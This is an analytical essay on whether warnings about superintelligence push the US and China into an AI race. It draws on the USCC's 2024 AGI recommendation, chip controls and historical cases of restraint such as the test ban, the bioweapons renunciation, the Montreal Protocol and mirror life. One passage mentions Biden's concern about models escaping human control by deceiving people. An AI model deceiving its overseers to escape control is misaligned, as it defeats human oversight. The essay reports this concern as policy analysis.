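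The national commission on AI mostly wrote about threats. By the paper's count, the commission's 2019 report refers to China 696 times, and 10.67% of its codings concerned militarization, compared with 3.34% for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, 1.60% concerned militarization and 20.32% concerned regulation. The militarization share was 43.7% in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, but that report was about AI and national security. A 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken presented AI as neither a threat nor a risk.

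Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think these differences depend largely on who is writing, because defence bodies look for adversaries and civilian departments look for things to regulate. They also suggest that the president may matter, since most of the threat texts date from Trump's first term, but they call this inconclusive. The second explanation looks weak, because advisory bodies, not the White House, wrote the two most military documents, and Trump's own 2020 order on government use of AI was closer to the risk version.

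Their figures on which codes appeared together bear more directly on whether warnings of catastrophe encourage a race:

| | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 0 | 18 |

Writers who mentioned catastrophe often discussed control or regulation in the same passage, but never militarization. Writers who mentioned an adversary discussed militarization 18 times and regulation once. This fits the view that warnings encourage restraint when the danger they describe threatens everyone.

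But the counts can't show how anyone reacted to a warning. If an official read a warning about catastrophe and then wrote a memo demanding that America beat China, the study would treat the two as unrelated texts. "Control" is also ambiguous, because it could mean control over AI or export controls. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells picked government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, risks or threats, so they can't say how often officials treat AI as an ordinary policy matter. Their documents also stop in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

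### How a race to AGI reached Congress

The best-known official call for a race to AGI is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress, published on 19 November 2024. The commissioners proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating" so that the project would have national priority.

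The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress defined AGI as AI that is "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive fields, and said it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched people would meet the first part of this definition but fail the second, which is closer to superintelligence, so Congress would have had trouble deciding when the proposed AGI programme had succeeded.

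The commissioners argued that whichever country led in key technologies would "tip the balance of power in its favor" and benefit economically far into the century. But they said this about several technologies, in a chapter that covers quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. To show what AI was worth, they cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. A machine that beat every human at every task would presumably be worth far more. The estimate supports investing in AI, but it gives Congress no information about AGI. The 793-page annual report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where the commissioners recommend racing for it.

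Their evidence about China doesn't describe a race to AGI either. Much of it suggests that the United States was comfortably ahead:

- Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors.
- Three American companies had 67% of the world cloud market, while China's three largest had about 8%.
- Alibaba's chairman said Chinese developers were at least two years behind their American peers.
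- The head of Baidu complained that China had too many language models, which wasted computing power.

The last complaint suggests that Beijing had not been pooling its chips in a Manhattan Project of its own. The commissioners also quoted researchers at CSET who found that most of the Chinese state's investment funds "fail to live up to their ambitions". Open Philanthropy had helped to fund CSET, so in this case at least, researchers with a link to the people who warned about AI provided some of the less alarming evidence.

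The chapter also contains basic mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, described OpenAI as "a closed model", and wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew the technology well had checked the text, though they don't make the recommendation wrong.

On the day the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The chapter shows only that China wanted to lead in AI more broadly and was spending heavily on it.

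### The hearing before the recommendation

The commissioners had drawn on a February 2024 hearing, the transcript of which was published as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Helberg opened the hearing with an argument about national power that doesn't depend on AGI. He argued that China has four times as many people as the United States, so if its workers became as productive as Americans, its economy could be four times as large and its military perhaps four times as strong. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that "technology dominance should be our north star".

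Someone could have made the same argument about steel or electricity. It would give Washington a reason to stay ahead in every important technology, even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence.

The experts were more cautious than Helberg. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said any military revolution from AI was "still in its infancy, if it happens at all". He expected most changes in the near and middle term to be gradual. His written recommendations included careful limits on Chinese access to technology, better American military AI, international rules, and talks with Beijing about the dangers, but not an AGI project. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND warned that China's military could use AI to spread propaganda, but said he had no direct evidence that it was doing so yet.

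CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* summarizes CSET researcher Ngor Luong's testimony about Chinese investment. Its first recommendation is that American policymakers need "accurate, evidence-based assessments of China's technological power". The summary doesn't mention an AGI project among her other recommendations.

The proposal seems to have come from one of the commissioners instead. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken recalled putting the idea to his colleagues. He isn't on the list of commissioners printed with the February hearing, so he probably joined later. Aschenbrenner's essay came out in June, between the hearing and the report, so he may have influenced the commission. But Kuiken didn't mention Aschenbrenner to Axios, and said only that AGI "seems to be the direction that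 everyone is headed".

Kuiken had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to find out how advanced it was. This was reasonable as a warning about Chinese ability. The Soviets had built an atomic bomb sooner than the Americans expected, and two months after the commission reported, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that startled Washington.

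The possibility that China has a secret AGI project is nearly impossible to refute as a reason to race. By this reasoning, the United States should hurry whether or not its spies find a Chinese project, because one they haven't found may be secret. A government that reasoned this way would have to race for any powerful technology it could imagine a rival wanting.

The commission's chapter seems to reframe an existing competition with China as a race for AGI. It describes ordinary competition over chips, cloud services and research, but its first recommendation is a crash programme for AGI. A claim about the power of AGI therefore probably shaped what the commissioners asked for, but it is unlikely to have created their wish to compete, because they were already worried about China. They only advise Congress and cannot fund a programme themselves.

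### The commission's account of Chinese fear

The commissioners came close to describing a security dilemma. They wrote that China's pursuit of national technology programmes was "often rooted in fear of being dominated by technologically superior foreign powers". They noted that in March 2023 China's government cited foreign "containment" as a reason to become self-reliant more quickly. They also thought that American export controls, together with China's own AI ambitions, had sped up the development of China's chip industry. They did not discuss whether an American Manhattan Project for AGI might frighten Beijing further.

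The commissioners also gave an example of how a government can become alarmed without hearing a warning. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo beat China's best Go player, and Chinese commentators later called this their country's "Sputnik moment". Two months after the match, the government published its national plan for AI. A plan of that size was probably under way before the match, but the match publicly showed officials what a foreign company could do. According to the commissioners, ChatGPT gave China's AI industry a second shock in late 2022.

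Both shocks came from products that anyone could see working, which supports the realist view that states notice powerful technology for themselves. People who warn about AI may still affect how officials interpret such demonstrations, but they don't control the timing.

### What happened to the danger

Axios asked Kuiken how he had accounted for the possibility that humans could lose control of AGI. He replied that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's. He agreed that there would be risks along the way that people would have to confront.

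Kuiken's answer addresses the danger that a hostile government would misuse AGI, but not the danger of losing control of it, because then neither government would have a capability it could use. He could have argued that Americans would be more careful, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's view, but he compared the two countries' political systems instead. His colleague Randall Schriver said he didn't think the Trump administration was completely against regulating AI. Schriver was more worried that America would be complacent while China "surged ahead".

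The commissioners recommended racing for AGI, the most powerful technology they discussed, without setting any conditions on safety. But elsewhere in the annual report, they asked Congress to look into the reliability of safety tests for consumer products and medical devices imported from China.

American and Chinese experts both wrote that military AI could make leaders act too hastily in a crisis, and that an enemy might corrupt the data a system relied on. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission often presented AI's unreliability as a problem for China's army. For example, Chinese commanders had no recent wars to collect training data from, and their leaders might not trust a machine's advice.

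The commissioners also thought regulation could hold Chinese AI back. Developers in China had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gave "safe" answers. They also had to submit thousands of questions that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A rival this heavily regulated is a poor example of one that will rush ahead without restraint, although the rules are mainly about censorship and so don't show that China takes catastrophic risks seriously.

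The commissioners noted that China had attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, agreed that month to talks with the United States, supported an American-led UN resolution in March 2024 and sent officials to meet Americans in Geneva in May. They called this engagement on international safety "surface-level" because Beijing would not make firm commitments on military AI. They may have been right about Beijing's intentions, but calling for a push to build AGI first was unlikely to test whether more serious talks were possible.

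Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, raised loss of control at a congressional hearing in June 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). He played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines, and said the machines were a form of AGI. He then said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" and that Congress could not let this happen. He also cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI".

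Critics of the warnings fear this combination. Krishnamoorthi described a danger to everybody, cited a remark by someone who was building the technology, and linked both to a contest with China. But he is one legislator, and his "wake-up call for Congress" could support safety laws as easily as a crash programme. His speech shows that the danger and the contest can appear together, but it gives no reason to think that the danger made him want to beat China.

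### What chip policy suggests about belief

Chip controls are better evidence than speeches of what officials believe, because they cost American companies money. An official who expected computing power to decide who reached AGI first would want to keep the best chips from China even at a large commercial cost. Biden's controls of October 2022 are consistent with that belief, but also with a more ordinary wish to weaken a rival's army or industry.

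Military use alone is a less convincing explanation for why the controls are so broad. The commission pointed out that military AI probably needs only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market needs, so China could supply its forces even if its companies were short of chips. At the February hearing, commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked Stokes whether the government could restrict only military uses. Stokes answered that separating them from commercial uses was "very hard, if not impossible". Controls broad enough to work would therefore hold back Chinese AI in general, whether officials feared AGI, better missiles or stronger competitors.

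Washington also left a large gap, because controls on exporting a chip don't automatically stop a foreign company from renting time on it over the internet. The Chinese voice-recognition company iFlytek, which the United States had blacklisted in 2019, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips. Reuters found in August 2024 that state-linked Chinese entities were using restricted chips through Amazon and other cloud providers. The US government had proposed that cloud companies check who their foreign customers were, but two years after the controls it still had no general power to restrict such access.

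A government convinced that computing power would determine which country leads this century would have had strong reason to close this gap first. The delay may reflect slow lawmaking and lobbying more than doubt about computing power's importance. Yet the commissioners called for an AGI race and described the gap in detail, but didn't ask Congress to close it in the recommendations at the start of the same chapter. They asked it to consider restricting imports of Chinese humanoid robots and grid batteries.

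Trump's later approval of H200 sales to China and his adviser's dismissal of imminent AGI are harder to reconcile with a belief that AI will be decisive. If whoever built AGI first would dominate everyone else, selling a competitor chips to build it would be reckless, unless the chips were too weak to matter.

An American official could, however, reasonably think that selling Nvidia chips in China has a strategic benefit, because it would keep Chinese programmers from switching to Huawei. Nvidia's strength lies partly in CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. As more programmers learn CUDA, more of them depend on Nvidia, so companies buy more of its chips. Huawei is trying to create the same cycle with its own chips and software, but Chinese programmers have complained about its bugs.

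That plan needs years to work, so it makes much more sense for someone who expects a long commercial contest than for someone who thinks AGI will soon end it. Trump's officials could therefore be sincere when they talk about winning a race, but mean winning market share. If so, warnings about superintelligence were not their reason for racing, though years of talk about AI's importance may have made people more receptive to the word "race".

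### When regulation became the threat

The American texts from 2025 don't fit either of the categories Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found. Trump and Vance presented AI mostly as an opportunity and regulation as one of the main dangers to it. In Paris, Vance said too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian governments had used AI for surveillance and propaganda, but this was a warning about how people use AI rather than about AI escaping its makers' control.

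In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill. Supporters argued that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China, but it did not become law. The dispute continued in January 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the administration's AI plan before the House. *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2026) reports that Democrats at the hearing attacked the administration's campaign against AI regulation in the states and abroad.

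Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country gives up safety rules in the hope of gaining security through AI dominance. He doesn't ask whether the race is real. He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation would achieve it. For that, he says, three things must be true:

- Moving faster must produce a lead that lasts.
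- Regulation must slow innovation substantially.
- The lead must be worth more to national security than the safeguards the country gave up.

He rejects all three. On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, although he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. On the third, he argues that weaker oversight would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, and biological weapons after that. In the longer term, he argues, countries would race to deploy AGI they could not control.

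Abiri's argument that leads disappear is strong against officials who want a lasting commercial advantage, but weaker against someone like Aschenbrenner, who sees a small gap as a reason to hurry. Abiri's last argument is a better reply to him, since a short lead is of little use if the winner can't control what it has built.

Abiri blames the persistence of the idea on companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He supports this with quotations from both, including OpenAI and Google. The quotations show that people used the race to argue against regulation, but not that they would have accepted it otherwise.

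In its April 2025 plan, the European Commission committed to making the EU a global leader in AI and stressed the need to become more competitive. That is an economic reason, which European officials could have had without believing in AGI or wanting to dominate China militarily. A phrase from one plan can't show everything they feared, but it does show that a government can want to lead in AI for the same reasons it wants to lead in cars or medicines. If American officials also had only economic reasons, the warnings would have had little to do with their decision to compete.

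## When warnings of danger led states to hold back

Officials who wrote about AI mostly left out the danger, but governments have sometimes given something up after warnings about other technologies. They have ended one kind of weapons test, destroyed stocks of germ weapons and phased out profitable chemicals, most readily when they could still get most of what they wanted by other means. Warnings have also had the opposite effect, and at least one terrorist leader wrote that his enemies' fears had drawn his attention to biological weapons.

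### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive dust, or fallout, fell on Marshall Islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September. The chemist Linus Pauling later gathered signatures from more than 9,000 scientists who wanted testing to end. They warned that fallout harmed people everywhere, especially children. Fallout contains strontium-90, which behaves like calcium in the body and builds up in growing bones. Volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth to measure it, and in 1961 they published results showing that the amount had risen during the 1950s.

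These warnings weren't enough on their own. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb in history. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, had estimated that fallout would eventually kill about 10,000 people for every megaton exploded. He recalls in his *Memoirs* that he asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume testing, and that Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians.

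A year later the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, and in July 1963 they agreed on a partial ban within two weeks. In a televised address on 26 July, President Kennedy gave four reasons for it: it would reduce tension and fallout, make it harder for more countries to get the bomb, and slow the arms race in a way that helped American security. He spoke most personally about fallout, and about children "with cancer in their bones", but fallout was only one of his four reasons.

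The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Americans wanted seven visits and Khrushchev offered two or three. The treaty stopped the tests that spread the most fallout, as campaigners had wanted, but these were also the tests that each side could detect from abroad.

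The three countries never tested in the atmosphere again. France kept doing so until 1974 and China until 1980, since neither had signed. The arms race also continued, and the United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 tests underground after 1963.

### Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet programme

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare, limited biological research to defence and ordered the destruction of American stocks of biological weapons. In his public statement, he warned that these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

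Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, had been urging the government to take this step. He argued mainly that germ weapons did not serve American power. They added little to the deterrent the United States already had in its nuclear weapons, and by working out how to use them, it was developing a cheap weapon that much poorer countries could copy. Nixon seems to have agreed about deterrence. His speechwriter William Safire recalled in *Before the Fall* that Nixon saw no need for germs because, if anyone used them against America, "we'll nuke 'em".

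The danger to humanity was therefore partly a public reason for a decision that Nixon also had military grounds to make. But the two reasons are hard to separate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, notes in *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that biological weapons could be devastating and cheap, but are unpredictable and slow. The danger that an epidemic might infect the attacker's own population makes it a poor weapon, so a general could agree with Meselson for military reasons alone.

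The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of germs in war but did not limit acquiring or stockpiling them (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). The convention banned developing, acquiring and stockpiling them, but it included no inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (2012) describe how the government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that tried to make germs more dangerous with new genetic methods. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only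 in 1992.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clear case of a state racing after it had promised not to, but there is little sign that warnings of catastrophe prompted it. Soviet biologists won funding by telling their leaders that the country was behind in genetics and that the new methods could produce weapons. Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret programme. If he is right, this false information did more to drive the Soviet programme than anything Meselson said about germs.

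The American renunciation held despite the Soviet cheating. In terms of the two-state example, L, the loss from falling behind, was small for the United States because its nuclear weapons would deter an attack even if it was wrong about its rival.

### Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses, or new genes for toxins and resistance to antibiotics, might escape from a laboratory. Scientists appear to have complied until February 1975, when about 140 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work. They set stricter precautions for riskier experiments, such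 as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The American government issued guidelines for the research it funded in 1976, and relaxed them within a few years when the feared accidents did not happen.

Asilomar is a popular precedent for AI, but the scientists gave up only about seven months of work, and states gave up almost nothing. The field was also small enough that its leaders could reach most of the people doing the experiments. The organizers left biological warfare off the agenda, so they never had to deal with a government that wanted the technology because it was dangerous, even though the Soviet program Biopreparat was preparing to use the same methods to make weapons.

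The agreement on the ozone layer required more of states and has lasted much longer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone above Antarctica. Two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon agreed to phase them out completely.

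The treaty was also a bargain for the countries that signed it. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites American government estimates that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have come out more than $1.3 trillion ahead. In terms of the two-state example, holding back was its best choice whatever other countries did. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

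Every country has now ratified the protocol. Cheating is also hard to hide, because monitoring stations can measure CFCs in the air. After 2012 they detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again once this became known.

*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) uses a version of the Collingridge dilemma to argue that such success should be rare. States with unequal abilities can't agree on much early on, and their later rules become firmer without changing much in substance. The test ban fits this fairly well, since a treaty that also bans underground tests has still not come into force. The Montreal Protocol doesn't fit, because states turned partial limits on CFCs into a ban. Substitutes probably made the difference, since refrigerator makers would accept any chemical that worked like a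 CFC.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block sunlight and freeze much of the land. A country that destroyed its enemy without suffering retaliation might therefore still starve. This case is the closest to the claim that a race to superintelligence has no winner, because it concerned a weapon that states considered essential to their survival.

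The science soon became less certain. By 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had found that the cooling would be much milder, closer to autumn than to winter. It would still have ruined harvests, but the finding weakened the claim that a first strike would be suicidal.

Leaders had heard the warning about nuclear winter. In a 1985 interview with The New York Times, President Reagan said that reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no victor, and compared its effects to those of a volcanic eruption that had once brought snow in July. But that year the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter gave no reason to change course. It thought the prospect made deterrence and Reagan's planned missile defences more important. Officials accepted the danger and used it to support what they were already doing.

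Mikhail Gorbachev gave the warning much more credit. He said in an interview in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. He and Reagan agreed in 1987 to eliminate their medium-range missiles, and larger cuts followed. But Gorbachev was speaking long afterwards, about a motive that reflected well on him. He also needed to spend less on weapons, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 had shown him what radiation could do. Futerman counted nuclear winter among the partial successes, though no state gave up its nuclear weapons because of it. The evidence supports only the claim that the warning gave Gorbachev, who already wanted cuts, another reason to make them.

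### Mirror life

The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize germs partly by how molecules fit together, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail.

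Scientists had discussed this danger since 1992, but it received little attention until 12 December 2024. That day, Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times, 38 biologists warned that a mirror microbe could cause an unstoppable pandemic or the collapse of ecosystems. Some of them had wanted to make one. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had worked towards a mirror cell with an American government grant, but gave up after studying the risks. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), the scientists used their 299-page technical report to ask researchers to pause and funders to refuse support.

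The restraint has held so far. Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be building a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded work in this direction, some as recently as 2019. Think Global Health quotes a statement, signed by researchers, funders and policymakers, that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to define red lines before anyone can cross them.

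In July 2026 the United States acted on part of this. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous, which, according to a footnote, includes creating mirror organisms. The policy carries out an order on gain-of-function research, which alters germs to study them and has long been disputed, so the biologists' warning probably added mirror life to a ban that was coming anyway. The ban has large gaps. Private companies can still use their own money, and according to another footnote, covering everyone in the United States would take a new law. The ban also does not cover purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

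It is too early to call this a success, because nobody has had to resist much temptation. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts the first mirror organism 10 to 30 years away. Biologists can also keep working on mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, the part of the field most likely to be useful. These molecules may lead to longer-lasting drugs, and participants at a 2026 US National Academies workshop thought they offered significant benefits and few risks.

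Experts also disagree more than the joint statements suggest. When organizers of a meeting polled 125 scientists, biosafety officers and others on how risky mirror life would be, the answers showed "notable uncertainty", according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*.

In RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) consider whether warnings about mirror life could backfire. They suggest that some people might still try to make it because they reject the warnings, believe they could control the risks, or think they could use it as a weapon. They advise the United States to avoid statements that could "spur strategic competition", to work with China from the start, and to promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so.

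Making that promise about a useful weapon would be reckless, but it makes sense here. If a mirror bacterium would spread everywhere, having a second one would not protect the United States from the first. In the two-state example, V and L are close to zero and C is enormous. A government will hold back alone only if it believes this, and one that thought it had found a vaccine might not believe it.

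### When warnings attracted interest

The best-known examples of warnings that backfired also involve biological weapons. Shiro Ishii was the Japanese army doctor behind Unit 731, which killed prisoners in experiments with plague and other diseases before and during the Second World War. In the usual story, he read about the 1925 Geneva Protocol and reasoned that a weapon bad enough to ban must be worth having.

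The evidence for this is thin. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* reports only that "it is said" that Ishii first became convinced when states signed the protocol. He set up his laboratory after two years of visiting American and European research facilities, and those visits could have given him the idea or strengthened it. He also needed the approval of senior army officers, who may have had different reasons. If the protocol did catch his attention, it was because it showed that other governments took these weapons seriously.

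Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote a message about chemical and biological weapons on 15 April 1999, which was found on a computer that a reporter obtained in Kabul in 2001. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes him as writing that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". Zawahiri added that the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. He and a colleague started a programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, but it never produced a usable weapon.

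This is strong evidence, because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to flatter his enemies. But he may have exaggerated how little the group knew. Harmouch (2026) traces its weapons work to a longstanding ambition, and Osama bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in an interview four months before Zawahiri's message. The group may already have wanted terrible weapons in general, and the warnings may have directed it towards a particular kind.

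The content of those warnings also matters. Zawahiri took from them that the weapons were easy to make, which is useful to a small group with little money. In one such warning, in 1997, the American defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to attack a city. Meselson had told Nixon much the same thing about cost, but Nixon led a rich country with nuclear weapons, so the low cost made the weapons less attractive to him.

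### Which of the conditions AI meets

These cases are more useful for showing which circumstances made it easier to hold back than for estimating how often warnings succeed. Historians and campaigners remember them because something notable followed the warning, and a list of warnings that governments ignored would be much longer. It would include the scientists' advice against the hydrogen bomb and their support for international control of atomic energy. The cases also differ in what counts as restraint, from a few months' delay to a worldwide ban.

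| Case | Military usefulness | Substitutes | Ease of verification | Agreement among experts | The rival's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | High | Underground tests | Easy from abroad | Partial: they disputed how many people fallout would harm | The Soviet Union complied; France and China did not join |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | Limited for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Very hard | Fairly broad on how unpredictable they were | The Soviet Union signed and cheated |
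| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Unclear at the time | Safer bacteria and laboratories | Hard, though most scientists published their work | Divided | Foreign scientists mostly joined the pause; the Soviet military later used the methods |
| CFCs, 1987 | Very low | Ready within years | Fairly easy, from air samples | Broad, though not yet on what caused the hole | Almost all producers joined |
| Nuclear winter, 1980s | Very high | None that states trusted | Possible for missiles, with inspectors | Divided on severity | The Soviet Union agreed to cuts, for several reasons |
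| Mirror life, since 2024 | Probably very low | Mirror molecules and ordinary cells | Hard | Fairly broad, with some uncertainty | No known project |

Substitutes seem to matter most. In each case where states gave up something specific and kept to it, they had another way to get what they wanted. Agreement among experts helped, but it can't have been essential, since scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. States didn't need to trust their rivals either. The United States gave up germ weapons while its rival cheated, and it could check compliance with the test ban for itself.

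AI meets few of these conditions. It is already useful to armies and companies, and a state that gave it up altogether would have no substitute. Experts disagree about the danger much more than they did about CFCs. Verification might be possible for the largest training runs, which need huge data centres, but it would be much harder for how people use a finished model. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) describes calls for an international agreement on even one use of AI, the making of biological weapons, as "disconnected from reality". Campaigners against fallout and CFCs could point to harm already measured in children's teeth or in the sky, whereas nobody can measure a catastrophe from superintelligence in advance.

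The comparison looks better if states only have to give up superintelligence. They could keep using the AI they already have, much as they kept testing bombs underground. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could control a superintelligence, it would resemble mirror life, which is no use as a weapon to anyone who understands it. Leaders who believed their warning would see superintelligence as both dangerous and useless to its owner, which is roughly what Nixon came to believe about biological weapons. But a leader who thinks his own engineers could control it will see something closer to the atomic bomb.

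China's behaviour is less discouraging than the Soviet Union's was, because there is little sign so far that it has a state project to build superintelligence. American talk about AI could change that and even weaken restraint in biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative article warns that if Chinese leaders hear that the United States wants to lock them out of a technology that might end humanity, they may start to suspect American intentions in biology too.

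Governments would also need to agree on where superintelligence begins. Gérard Escher of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation, argued for clear and narrow red lines on mirror biology instead of sweeping global frameworks (*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). One such line could be the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins. Some scientists want to prevent anyone from making one because it could be a key step towards a whole mirror organism, according to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). AI researchers have not agreed on a comparable step, and companies improve their models a little at a time, so a government could pass the dangerous point while believing it was only improving its existing AI.

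## What warnings about AI have restrained so far

Warnings about AI have mostly led American officials to ask companies for information, such as safety reports, notice of accidents and an early look at new models, but have not led Washington to limit how capable those models can be. When the heads of leading companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted to stay ahead of China. But three months earlier, he had signed an order to vet the most powerful models after one of them proved very good at finding ways into computer systems.

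### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden signed the first major federal measure, an executive order, on 30 October 2023. He opened it by writing that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". He used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, several times what experts think GPT-4 needed. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies also had to report how they protected each model's weights and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities.

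Biden was concerned about models that might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control by deceiving people. People who warn about superintelligence had long raised the last of these concerns, so their ideas had probably reached whoever drafted his executive order on AI. His aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that Biden also found more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which he watched at Camp David.

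The reporting rules put little burden on companies, which did not have to delay or withhold a model. Few if any models released while the order was in force were known to have crossed the main threshold. The order also led to a plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. Biden asked in the order for a memorandum on AI and national security, which he issued a year later. In it he told agencies that the United States must lead the world in developing safe AI and that they should adopt AI faster.

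Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform because, they said, the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That passage did not mention China. Trump committed to American dominance in AI three days later, in a new order, so the race argument explains the new policy better than it explains the repeal.

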